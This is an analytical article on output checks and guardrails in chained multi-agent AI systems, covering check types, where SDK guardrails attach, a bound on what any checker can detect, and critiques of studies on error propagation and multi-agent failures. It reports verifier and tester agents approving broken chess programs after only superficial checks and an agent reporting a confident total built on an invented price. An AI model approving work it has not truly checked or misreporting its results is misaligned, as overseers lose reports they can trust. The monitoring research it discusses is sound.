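# Output validation and guardrails in chained multi-agent AI systems

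## How output checks work and what they can see

An agent chain is a sequence of AI agents in which each agent works on the output of an earlier one. Developers use chains to split up long jobs. For example, one agent gathers material, another draws conclusions from it, and a third writes up the result. So that people don't have to read every intermediate output, developers add automatic tests, called output checks, between the agents or at the end of the chain to determine whether an output may be used. These checks usually catch visibly broken outputs, but they have far more trouble with fluent, tidy ones that are wrong because information was missing at the start.

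Suppose a housing association is thinking of buying an old building and has four agents work on the surveyor's report. The report has forty pages, and page 31 describes rot in the roof timbers that would cost £140,000 to repair. The upload fails halfway, so the researcher agent receives only pages 1 to 20, and nothing in the file marks the cut. The researcher extracts findings of dry walls, sound foundations, new wiring and a few cracked windows. The analyst prices the repairs at £18,000, and the writer produces a two-page memo recommending the purchase. The reviewer compares the memo with the analyst's notes, finds that every number matches, and approves it.

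A very good researcher agent might have noticed that it is odd for a survey not to mention the roof. Otherwise each agent did its job properly on the text it had. This was what engineers call a silent failure, because no error message appeared anywhere.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines an agent as a language model, the tools it can use, and a set of instructions. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input, so the survey chain has three handoffs. As Willison explains in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, OpenAI's software uses the word more narrowly, for an agent choosing to pass execution to another agent almost as if it were calling a tool. The wider sense suits chains better because text passes between agents in the same way when a programmer has fixed the order in advance. A guardrail is an input or output check inside a running system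 that can block, repair or flag what it checks. A checker's view is everything it can consult when it decides. The reviewer's view was the memo and the analyst's notes, neither of which mentioned the roof.

### The kinds of check

Checks differ mainly in how much evidence they use. The simplest ones look only at form, such as whether the output parses, whether a required field is present, and whether the date field contains a date. These checks are worth having. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) lists format violations among five recurring types of invalid output from language models, and reports that they remain frequent even when software constrains the output during generation. But format checks can't establish whether the analyst's £18,000 is correct, because any other sum would be just as well formed.

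Fixed rules add what the programmer knows about the task, for example that repair costs must be positive, that the items must add up to the total, and that the memo must give the building's address. Such rules descend from the acceptance test in the recovery block, a fault-tolerance scheme that Randell introduced in 1975 (Randell and Xu, *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, 2025). A rule misses any error that the programmer did not provide for, and programmers sometimes leave such gaps knowingly. In an example from Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a sorting program passes if its output is in order and has the same sum as the input, so the rule accepts 2, 3, 4 as a sorting of 5, 1, 3. Checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input would catch this error but takes more computation.

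Plausibility checks usually rely on an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to assess whether the output looks reasonable. The judge has general knowledge, so it can flag a repair bill of £18 for a whole building. But it checks only plausibility, so it passes any false statement that could easily have been true, such as a wrong figure of £18,000 for repairs to an old building in fair condition. Summarising half a document often produces such statements, because the first twenty pages of a survey are coherent and well written, and a summary of them will be too.

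A consistency check needs no knowledge of buildings. If the memo puts the repairs at £18,000 on one page and £81,000 on the next, at least one figure is wrong. But the check misses any error that the compared texts share, and texts in a chain share a lot because later ones are based on earlier ones. The memo agrees with the analysis because the writer copied it. Asking several models separately prevents this copying, but models and checkers can still share blind spots. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) includes this possibility in its model of stacked checks.

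A grounding check compares each statement in the output with a separate source text and flags whatever the source does not support. It passes false statements that appear in the source, and it passes texts that leave out something important. If the developer gives the reviewer the researcher's summary as the source, the check can show only that the writer was faithful to that summary. The memo would pass even if the reviewer had the file that the researcher received, because pages 1 to 20 support every line of it.

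A completeness check compares what the agents had and used with what the task required. Someone has to supply the requirements, such as a page count, a list of headings that every building survey must cover, or the number of records that a database query should return. A check that is given the count "20 of 40 pages" can easily catch the failure in the survey chain. Without such a requirement, an omission leaves no sentence to flag. Gutiérrez's five types are ungrounded content, contradiction, faulty deduction, improper content and broken format. All five are defects in the text itself, and omission is not among them, although Gutiérrez allows that there may be more types. A completeness check passes false material as long as nothing required is missing, and it also misses any gap that its list of requirements does not cover.

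The strongest evidence for checking an output is a known answer. Comparing the output with a known answer misses an error only if the answer itself is wrong or the comparison does not cover the error, as when a set of software tests never tries the input that fails. Running systems seldom have a known answer, because people use them on questions that have not been settled. Researchers have one when they plant an error themselves, so they can measure what other checks miss.

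### Where current products attach their checks

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's kit for building agents in code. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer can attach tool guardrails to individual function tools, but an input guardrail works only on the first agent in the chain and an output guardrail only on the one that gives the final answer. So if all four agents in the survey chain work within one run, an output guardrail on the analyst won't run when the analyst passes its figures to the writer. A developer could presumably avoid this by starting each agent as a separate run, which would make every agent both the first and the last agent in its run.

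OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the kit's documentation for JavaScript programmers, describes checks on an agent's input and output. An output guardrail runs a function on the agent's output and halts the run with an error if the function flags a problem. In the sample code, the function gives a second agent only the text of the response and asks whether it contains any maths. Because a guardrail is an ordinary function, a developer could also have it fetch the surveyor's original file and count the pages, but the developer has to think of doing so. Input guardrails run alongside the model by default, so the agent may already have used tools by the time a guardrail stops it.

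Tool guardrails run before or after every call to their tool, or both, and can replace the tool's result with a rejection message. They are the promising option for the survey. If a function tool fetched the file, a guardrail on that tool could have compared the page count with the expected one before any agent started writing. OpenAI notes that tool guardrails do not cover its hosted tools or the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and apply patches to code.

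Pydantic, a company that makes data-validation software, uses a similar first-and-last pattern to OpenAI's in its agent framework. The input guardrail first runs on the first request to the model, and the output guardrail runs on the final output.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a ready-made grounding check as part of Amazon Bedrock, its service for building on language models. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check compares a source text, the user's query, and the model's response. The check returns one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the query. The developer sets a minimum for each, from 0 to 0.99, and can have the system block any response that scores below either minimum. In the documentation's example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and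 the user asks for the capital of Japan. The response "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but fails on relevance.

The check can also catch a correct number with the wrong label. In a second example, a bank's source text gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit-card payments, so a response that calls it the transaction charge is ungrounded. The check has two tiers. On the Classic tier, which is the default, anything the source does not state lowers the score, including reasonable inferences. An analyst agent's output is largely inference, so it might score badly on this tier even when it is right. The Standard tier allows for reasoning.

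Neither tier tests the source. When a system searches a company's documents and answers from what it finds, the search results serve as the reference source, as AWS described when it introduced the feature. A page that the search missed is therefore missing from both the answer and the source used to check it. AWS also caps the source at 100,000 characters and the response at 5,000. At 3,000 characters a page, the complete forty-page survey would come to 120,000 characters, so the developer would have to cut or split it before the check could use it. The two-page memo, at 6,000 characters, would also be over its limit.

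AWS's design guidance *Secure agent inputs and outputs* recommends much wider coverage, with a check on every channel through which text reaches an agent, including messages from other agents. It lists thin coverage of those messages as a common problem and places patchy checking between agents at level two of its five-level maturity scale. But the guidance is about security. Its filters look for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) and for leaks of passwords and personal data, so a courteous memo with the wrong repair bill would pass them at all three handoffs.

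### The limit on what any checker can detect

Even the most capable checker at the end of the chain is limited by what it can see. Two rates measure its performance. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags.

1. A checker that gets the same view in two cases gives the same verdict in both. (If it has a random element, it has the same chance of raising a flag in both.)
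2. So a checker without randomness amounts to a division of all possible views into a group that it flags and a group that it passes.
3. The detection rate is the probability that a wrong output comes with a view from the flagged group. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a right output does.
4. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one group of outcomes. The flagged group is one such group.
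5. Therefore the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between the views that wrong outputs produce and the views that right outputs produce.

The bound also holds for a checker with a random element, because such a checker is a mixture of fixed ones and an average of gaps cannot be larger than the largest gap. The result is standard in statistics, and Gutiérrez applies it to verifiers of model output under the name Le Cam's method. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* gives an equivalent form, in which the share of errors missed and the share of false alarms for the best possible test add up to one minus the distance. The best possible checker therefore separates the two kinds of output perfectly when the distance is 1 and does no better than chance when it is 0.

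The survey chain shows how a distance of 0 comes about. In runs where the upload lost the second half, the analyst's notes and the memo are the same whether page 31 describes rotten timbers or a sound roof. A reviewer who sees only the notes and the memo must therefore flag good and bad memos at the same rate, so one who flags 60% of the bad memos also flags 60% of the good ones.

Suppose the check can also see the page count. The association runs a hundred surveys through the chain, ten uploads fail halfway, and five of those ten lose a serious defect. If complete surveys always give correct memos, the chain produces 5 wrong memos and 95 correct ones. A check that flags every short file catches all 5 wrong memos but also stops 5 of the 95 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The check still can't determine whether a roof is rotten, but the page count is enough to identify the cases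 in which nobody downstream could know.

If a writer works only from the analyst's notes, the best checker of the notes does at least as well as the best checker of the memo, because a checker of the notes can run the writer on them and apply any memo checker to the result. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Each rewriting therefore leaves the distance unchanged or shrinks it. The distance can grow again only if new evidence enters, for instance when an agent reopens the survey, queries a database or telephones the surveyor.

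The ceiling applies to the best possible checker. A real LLM judge performs somewhere below it, and experiments are needed to measure the gap. Rewriting an output can therefore help a real checker even though it cannot raise the ceiling. For example, a weak judge may catch an arithmetic slip that it would have missed in a dense paragraph if a writer agent sets out the sums line by line. The theorem therefore allows, but does not require, the fall in detection that researchers have measured along a four-agent chain. Detection may be poor because the checker's view did not contain the evidence, or because the checker had the evidence and failed to use it. A stronger model may fix the second problem, but it helps with the first only if it also gathers more evidence.

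### From detection rates to the share of errors that get through

The two rates do not by themselves tell a developer how far to trust a flag, or a pass. For that one also needs the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with. Suppose 5% are wrong, and a checker detects 60% of those and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest. In a thousand outputs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
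| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 flagged outputs, 30 are wrong, which is 24%. Of the 875 that pass, 20 are wrong, or 2.3%. The 24% comes from Bayes' rule, which Gutiérrez writes out for a group of critics. The check cuts the error rate among the outputs that go forward by more than half, but about three in four flags are false alarms. People who review the flagged outputs will find those false alarms, but nothing marks the 20 wrong outputs that passed. Melliar-Smith saw the same problem with acceptance tests, where a log of rejections helps to find the needless ones but a wrongly accepted result is harder to locate.

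The shares of flagged and passing outputs that are wrong change with the inputs, even if the checker stays the same. For example, a fault in the upload might raise the overall share of wrong outputs from 5% to 20%. If the checker still flags the same percentage of wrong outputs and the same percentage of right ones, 60% of flagged outputs are now wrong, as are 10% of those that pass. A team that had found 2.3% of passing outputs to be wrong in a good month would have no reason to suspect the increase from how the outputs look. The checker's two flagging rates may well change too, because when errors come from missing input, it can see the same thing whether an output is right or wrong.

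The developer also can't just turn up the checker's sensitivity, because that would raise false alarms too. The detection rate of the checker in the table is 50 percentage points above its false alarm rate, so the distance between the views is at least 0.5. If it is exactly 0.5, a detection rate of 90% requires false alarms on at least 40% of right outputs. The checker would then miss only 5 of the 50 wrong outputs, but it would flag at least 425 outputs, of which 45 are wrong.

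When the distance is 0.5, adding a second checker of the same quality cannot raise the gap above 50 points if both read the same view, because the pair counts as one checker of that view. If the two erred independently and a flag from either stopped an output, they would catch 84% of wrong outputs and stop 19% of right ones, a gap of 65 points. That exceeds the limit, so their errors cannot be independent. To get past 50 points, at least one checker would have to read something outside the shared view, such as the other twenty pages of the survey.

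## A false figure in a four-agent financial report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how error detection changes along a chain much like the one that handled the building survey. A researcher agent extracts exact figures from a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An analyst computes yearly changes and ratios from the researcher's text alone, and a writer turns the results into a narrative of 300 to 500 words. A reviewer then checks the narrative for internal consistency without seeing the filings. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

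The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings with expert answers. Singh and Pawar dropped ten with no number to alter and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the other 140 as longer assignments with several parts. Once the researcher had finished each assignment, a program altered two or three figures in its text, 346 across the 140 assignments. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40%, and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points. The analyst received the altered text with no sign of the change. Unlike in the survey chain, nothing was missing from the text, but some of its numbers were wrong.

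### From a cost figure to a finding

The running example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent producing what it sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion and the altered one is $71.2 billion. The researcher's text simply states the altered figure, which anyone with the filing could check in a minute. The analyst uses it to calculate an 8.3% rise over the previous year. The writer then reports that Boeing faced serious cost pressure, with supply chain trouble raising costs 8.3% to $71.2 billion. The reviewer finds the analysis well structured and approves it.

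The later agents added their own errors. If the analyst's arithmetic is right, the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so the true figure means costs fell by about 4%, and the writer explained a rise that never happened. Checking the 8.3% increase requires both years' costs, and checking the remark about cost pressure requires working out which figures it is based on.

The altered figure is 12.8% above the true one, below the 15% minimum for dollar amounts, so the Boeing case is probably an illustration and not one of the 346. Its growth rate, total and explanation agree, so it would pass a consistency check.

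### Detection after each agent

Two checkers read each agent's output. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, played a forensic auditor and had to flag suspicious claims by reasoning alone, without the source. The other checker was a number matcher, an ordinary program that compared the figures with FinanceBench's answer, the supporting passages from the filing, and the researcher's text before it was altered, allowing differences of up to 1%.

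| Text checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final report, both checkers missed 82 of the 346 altered figures (23.7%). Detection fell most at the first handoff, by 11.6 points for the judge and 18.8 for the matcher. It barely changed between the writer and the reviewer, which mostly edits.

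Singh and Pawar's table puts detection in the researcher's text at 97.7%, so about eight of the 346 planted errors escaped both checkers there and were found only later. They nevertheless say that every planted error was detectable in that text, and conclude that the chain itself made errors invisible. Their breakdown by error looks less bleak than the averages, since at least one checker found 244 errors (70.5%) at every stage. Another 37 were detectable only in the researcher's text, and 31 were detectable up to the analyst's text but not after it.

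Detection can fall because a checker reads the false figure and passes it, or because the figure has dropped out of the text. The experiment does not separate the two. Figures often drop out. In a later experiment with no checks and a different model running the agents, 92.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's text, 65.9% were in the writer's and 60.7% were in the final report. A 500-word narrative can't fit every figure, so some of the 82 undetected errors may have dropped out too, which is harmless unless the report keeps a conclusion drawn from them. If the writer keeps the 8.3% rise and leaves out the $71.2 billion, a program looking for the altered figure will presumably count the error as gone, although the report is still wrong.

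### Stronger judges at the first stage

Singh and Pawar then gave the researcher's text, where errors are easiest to see, to four other models with the same kind of instruction. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, caught 51.4% of the altered figures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 72.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 75.7%, but the test had too few errors to distinguish either result from GPT-4o's 72.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the newest of the four, caught 87.0% (95% confidence interval 83.2 to 90.5%). The test included none of the leading models of autumn 2026.

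All four judges caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts. Qwen3.5 caught 98.0% of the percentages and 85.6% of the dollar amounts, and Llama 3 caught 71.4% and 49.3%. A company of Boeing's size could have spent 12.8% more than it did, so the false figure looks plausible. Percentages in financial reports are often small, and moving one by several points can make it implausible, as when a profit margin of 4% becomes 14%. Singh and Pawar describe the shifts in percentages as 30% or more. Their program moved percentages by at most 12 points, so they can only mean relative changes, such as a growth rate that goes from 10% to 13%. A judge may also be able to recompute a percentage from two amounts on the same page, but it can't recompute an amount that stands alone. Only 49 of the 346 altered figures were percentages, so a single catch changes a judge's detection rate for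 percentages by about two points.

Qwen3.5 caught 85.6% of the altered dollar amounts without a source. This is odd if, as the paper argues, the limit on judges is structural because plausible figures can't be caught without the truth. Qwen3.5 may have memorized the filings, which are public, or the altered figures may have been inconsistent with other numbers in the researcher's text. It may also just flag a lot of figures. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for any of the judges, so nobody can rule this out. The missing rates also make the stage-by-stage results harder to interpret. If GPT-4o generally flags less in polished prose than in a list of figures, part of its decline in detection would come with fewer false alarms.

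Using a second judge helps less when both judges tend to miss the same errors, as Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek did. Together they caught 321 of the errors, and both missed 25. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 11.

The paper also states that Qwen3.5 would catch only 60 to 65% of the errors in the final report, but this is a projection, since nobody ran Qwen3.5 on the later stages. Scaling Qwen3.5's 87.0% by GPT-4o's relative decline gives about 61%. This assumes that a stronger judge's catch rate falls by the same proportion along the chain as a weaker one's. That is reasonable where the figure no longer appears in the text, but less so where catching the error takes arithmetic that a stronger model would do better.

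### Gates at the handoffs

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar ran all four agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements: no checks, a number matcher after the reviewer, and the same matcher at each of the three handoffs. At each handoff, the matcher flagged any figure more than 2% from the reference value and instructed the next agent to use the correct one.

| | No check | End check | Gates |
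|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates worked. Of the 210 altered figures that survived in the unchecked reports, 163 did not appear in the gated ones. Another nine survived only in the gated reports. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels on these two counts, but only this reading fits its survival rates.) The three gates added about 0.9 seconds to a run, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct figure.

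The design does not isolate the timing of verification, although Singh and Pawar say it does and conclude that when one verifies matters more than whether one verifies. The end check could not correct anything, because no agent came after it and nothing sent the report back. The survival rate counts false figures left in the report, so the end check could not lower it, however many errors it flagged. The 2.3-point difference between the unchecked and end-checked reports amounts to eight false figures and is presumably chance.

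A fairer comparison would let the end check block a report or return it to the writer with corrections. That end check might do fairly well, since the matcher in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the altered figures in the final reports. Early correction would probably still do better, because at the first handoff somebody only has to replace $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion, while at the end they also have to remove the growth rate and the sentence about cost pressure. But the experiment did not measure this advantage, because it compared early correction with no correction at all.

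The result also depends on the reference values available to the gates. The matcher in the first experiment had FinanceBench's answer, the relevant passages, and the researcher's text from before the alteration. Singh and Pawar list no other reference values for the gates, so the gates presumably had the same ones. A company using such a chain would have no expert answer, and no clean earlier text either, because in real use the researcher agent itself makes the mistake. It would usually have the filing, but a filing contains many numbers, and the gate would have to identify which one a sentence refers to. A gate that accepted anything within 2% of any number in the document would pass many false figures. The 16.2% is therefore best read as what correction can achieve when the right value is already known.

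Even then, a tolerance of 2% would let through errors of up to about $1.3 billion in Boeing's costs. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they did not test errors under 5%, which may be more common in practice. They also did not compare the gates with handoffs that use fixed data fields, which might keep a figure together with its source.

The end-checked reports scored half a point higher on quality than the gated ones. The evaluator judged internal consistency without access to the true figures, so a coherent report built on the false $71.2 billion figure could score higher than one that left the figure out. In 87 of the 266 catches, the next agent dropped the false figure without carrying the correct one forward. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input instead of attaching a note about it.

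However, gating may have lowered quality by less than half a point. The end check changed nothing in the reports it read, yet they scored 0.28 points higher than the unchecked ones, a difference that must come from chance or from something the paper does not describe. The gated reports scored 0.23 points below the unchecked ones. This difference is smaller, so it may not come from the checks either.

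### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar model the chain as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of each step depends only on the current state. An error starts as a raw fact, turns into a derived number, then into narrative, and finally becomes invisible. The escape rate at each handoff is one minus the share of errors that its gate detected. Gate 1 detected 75.4%, gate 2 51.7% and gate 3 10.7%, which gives

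P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

The measured survival was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding, unit conversion and numbers in unfamiliar formats.

A more basic problem is that multiplying these rates is valid only if each one is conditional on the step before. The rate for gate 2 would have to be the share of errors escaping gate 1 that also escape gate 2, but in the paper every rate is a share of all 346 errors. Gate 1 flagged 261 of them and missed 85. All three gates together flagged 266 (76.9%), so gates 2 and 3 caught only 5 of the 85 that gate 1 had missed. If the gates had erred independently, which the multiplication requires, gates 2 and 3 would have caught about 48. The share that no gate flagged was 23.1%, more than twice what the formula gives. Survival was lower than that because figures also drop out of the text unflagged.

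The later gates were useful too. Gate 2 flagged 179 errors, of which gate 1 had already flagged at least 174, but these repeated flags seem to have led to the removal of many altered figures. After gate 1, the analyst's text still contained 70.2% of the altered figures, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked chain. After gate 2, the writer's text contained 24.6%, compared with 65.9%. Singh and Pawar advise developers to invest in gate 1 first because it detects the most errors, but much of the removal came later, and nobody ran the chain with gate 1 alone.

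Gate 3, at the last handoff, flagged 10.7% of all the altered figures. Only 24.6% were still in the writer's text by then, so the gate caught a little over four in ten of those it could have found. In the first experiment, which had no gates, the matcher found 65.0% of the altered figures in the writer's text. The paper again divides by the original total, which gives an escape rate of 89.3% at gate 3, and Singh and Pawar take this to mean that errors embedded in narrative are almost unrecoverable. The same formula underlies their untested forecast that 8 to 12% of errors would survive a gated chain of six agents.

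### Do errors grow or shrink along a chain?

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors change along a chain of agents. The study ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general-knowledge topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything earlier agents had written. A scoring program split the answers into single claims, compared them with reference facts, and combined the result with an LLM judge's verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in two-agent chains.

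The study has a serious confound, so this improvement, which looks like the opposite of a snowball, may not come from passing work along a chain. GPT-5.3's average score equals the first agents' average to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's score equals that of the last agents in three-agent chains. It seems that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. The improvement could then come from how Llama writes, or from how the scorer treats its writing.

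Accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, while a single agent reached 0.792. One explanation is that later agents deleted claims, since removing a doubtful claim improves the score without making the answer more accurate. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of them, made 7.3% worse, and deleted or wrongly "corrected" another 15.2%.

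Even a clean version of this result could be compatible with the financial one. A model can often correct a false claim about photosynthesis from general knowledge, but the analyst had no such knowledge of Boeing's costs and could work only from the researcher's text.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how the effect of an error depends on which agents receive it. They ran three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a sequence, a debate and a vote, on HotpotQA questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared each run with a matching run that contained an inserted error. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input got the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent got it. The drop also varied by arrangement. With the 14-billion-parameter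 model and the error in the shared input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback rounds.

The financial chain is about as exposed as it could be by this measure. Singh and Pawar altered only one agent's text, but every later agent depended on that text, so the error effectively reached them all.

Yu and colleagues also built a model called REPA that predicts how far an error will spread. It starts from z, the measured difference between the source input with the error and without it, on four scales such as factual error and irrelevance. For each agent they fit one matrix, A, for how differences in the source and in earlier messages show up in the agent's input, and another, M, for how the agent's output changes in response. For three agents in a row, the predicted change in the last output is

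M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁A₁z,

and where a workflow branches, the model adds up the paths. This too is a product along a chain, but Yu and colleagues fit each factor to what actually arrived at that agent, which is the conditioning that Singh and Pawar's rates lack.

REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly they spread errors, and its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression straight from source to final output. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26 on scales from 0 to 1. It is therefore more useful for identifying which workflows spread errors most than for predicting how much the output will change. Another weakness is that the LLM judge that scored the differences was told the intended error, though it was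 also instructed not to treat this as evidence.

### When a judge counts a reported error as a new one

Studies of error propagation must decide whether an error has spread, and a judge can get this wrong. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdraws a finding from an earlier version of the same study for this reason. In the study, a planner, a booking agent and an adviser plan a trip. The booking agent's instructions name the wrong destination and tell it to repeat that destination in every update. In one condition the agents exchange no messages, and in another each agent sees everything the others write.

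The earlier version reported that sharing messages raised the rate of false statements, and called this contamination. Its runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues re-scored a later set of runs that showed the same pattern. In the later runs, a GPT-4o mini judge had compared each output with six true facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them. The share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without sharing to 0.554 with it.

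But suppose the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona. It has found the error and reported it, and the judge flags it for mentioning Lisbon. Rodrigues therefore splits the rate of mentions into false values that an agent asserts as its own and false values that it attributes to someone else:

mentions = assertions + attributions.

Any difference between two conditions splits the same way. Agents that see one another's messages have more errors to report, so attributions will probably rise even if no agent believes anything false.

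Three judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba relabelled 1,832 outputs on this basis. With agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sharing raised mentions by 0.200 but changed assertions by −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of the 50 outputs from planners and advisers that had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the correct destination. The booking agent asserted the wrong destination in 80% of its outputs with sharing and 96% without. Planners and advisers running on Llama 3.3 70B sometimes adopted the error, asserting the wrong destination in 2 of the 40 outputs they produced after seeing the booking agent's messages.

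The evidence against contamination also has limits. The main comparison includes only ten trials with sharing, and no human labels yet confirm the judges' readings. The prompts also asked agents to point out discrepancies, but when Rodrigues removed these requests in new trials in November 2026, mentions still rose with sharing. In the new trials with the original prompts, the effect of sharing on assertions was unclear. Assertions fell by 0.051 if two Claude judges had to agree on a label, and rose by 0.016 if either judge's label was enough.

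The result was clearer with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as all three agents and the judge. In 16 trials per condition, sharing lowered the rate of assertions from 0.156 to 0.018 and raised the rate of mentions from 0.345 to 0.573. Rodrigues found the same pattern with another Claude model as judge, though models from the same family may share a bias when they grade one another.

The planner could dispute the booking agent's claim because its own instructions named the right destination. The financial analyst had no correct value to check against until a gate supplied one, and the same scoring problem could then arise. If the analyst writes that costs were $63.1 billion, corrected from $71.2 billion, a program that only looks for the false number would count it as a surviving error. The 70.2% that remained after gate 1 may therefore include some errors that the analyst had already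 corrected.

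## Tester agents that approve work that fails

Unlike the reviewer in the financial chain, which never saw the company filings, a tester in a team of programming agents can read the program and often run it. Such testers still approve programs that don't work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess game that agents wrote on ChatDev, an open-source framework that imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer, code reviewer and tester. The game compiled and passed the review phases, but no agent had checked it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that made it unusable.

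Agents can approve faulty work even when they write proper tests. On another framework, MetaGPT, a team tested its chess program with one legal move for each of five pieces, such as the knight from b1 to c3 and the bishop from c1 to a3. The tests included no illegal moves, so a program that let any piece move anywhere would pass all five.

Both teams had the information they needed. Cemri and colleagues chose easy tasks with many solutions online, and GPT-4o, which both teams ran on, can presumably describe how a bishop moves. The testers' instructions don't fully explain the failures, because many verifier agents were prompted to check thoroughly but checked only whether the code compiled or contained TODO comments.

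### A taxonomy of team failures

The chess programs come from the work behind MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six experts read 150 traces (full logs of runs) from five frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts noted what went wrong, without starting from a list of expected failures, and grouped their notes until further traces added nothing new.

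Three annotators then independently labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It probably helped that they had just settled the definitions together. On two frameworks that were not used to build the taxonomy, agreement was 0.79.

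The result was 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. When checked against human labels, o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs. Most of the evidence about faulty checkers therefore comes from an LLM judge whose labels are sometimes wrong.

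| Verification failure | What happens | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the goal | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip the check or check only part of the result | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agents check the result or a decision, but not well enough to validate it | 9.1% |

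These percentages must be shares of the failures, not of the 1,642 traces as Cemri and colleagues present them, because the figures for all 14 modes add up to 100%. A separate count supports this reading, since o1 flagged incorrect verification in 169 of the 400 traces that ran on open models, which is already 10.3% of 1,642. The rate also depended heavily on the model, with 44 of 200 traces flagged for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 125 of 200 for the much smaller CodeLlama-7B.

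Incomplete and incorrect verification are hard to tell apart. Cemri and colleagues use ChatDev's chess game as an example of incomplete verification and MetaGPT's as an example of incorrect verification, although neither team of agents had tested the rules.

Another of their examples, like the survey chain, starts with missing input. The agents have to work out what Scarlett spent on an aquarium, rocks, coral, fish food and 20 fish, but the maths problem gives no price for the fish. The assistant writes a short program that enters the fish at $20.00. The program runs without an error, and the assistant reports a total of $43. The sum is correct for the numbers in the program, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't help. Someone had to notice that the program used the number of fish as their price.

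### Faulty checks in failed and successful runs

A run can succeed despite incorrect verification, which appeared in 25% of ChatDev's failed runs and 20% of its successful ones. For MetaGPT, the figures were 27.8% and 16.7%. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 10 to 20 runs, in which a single run would change the figure by at least five points.

Even a large and reliable difference would only be a correlation. Hard tasks can cause both wrong programs and weak checks. The label is also more likely to be applied to failed runs, because a careless check is easier to notice when it lets a wrong program through. Cemri and colleagues did not give o1 the outcomes of the runs, but the traces may sometimes have contained enough information to infer them. Testing whether better checking improves results requires changing the checking and running the system again.

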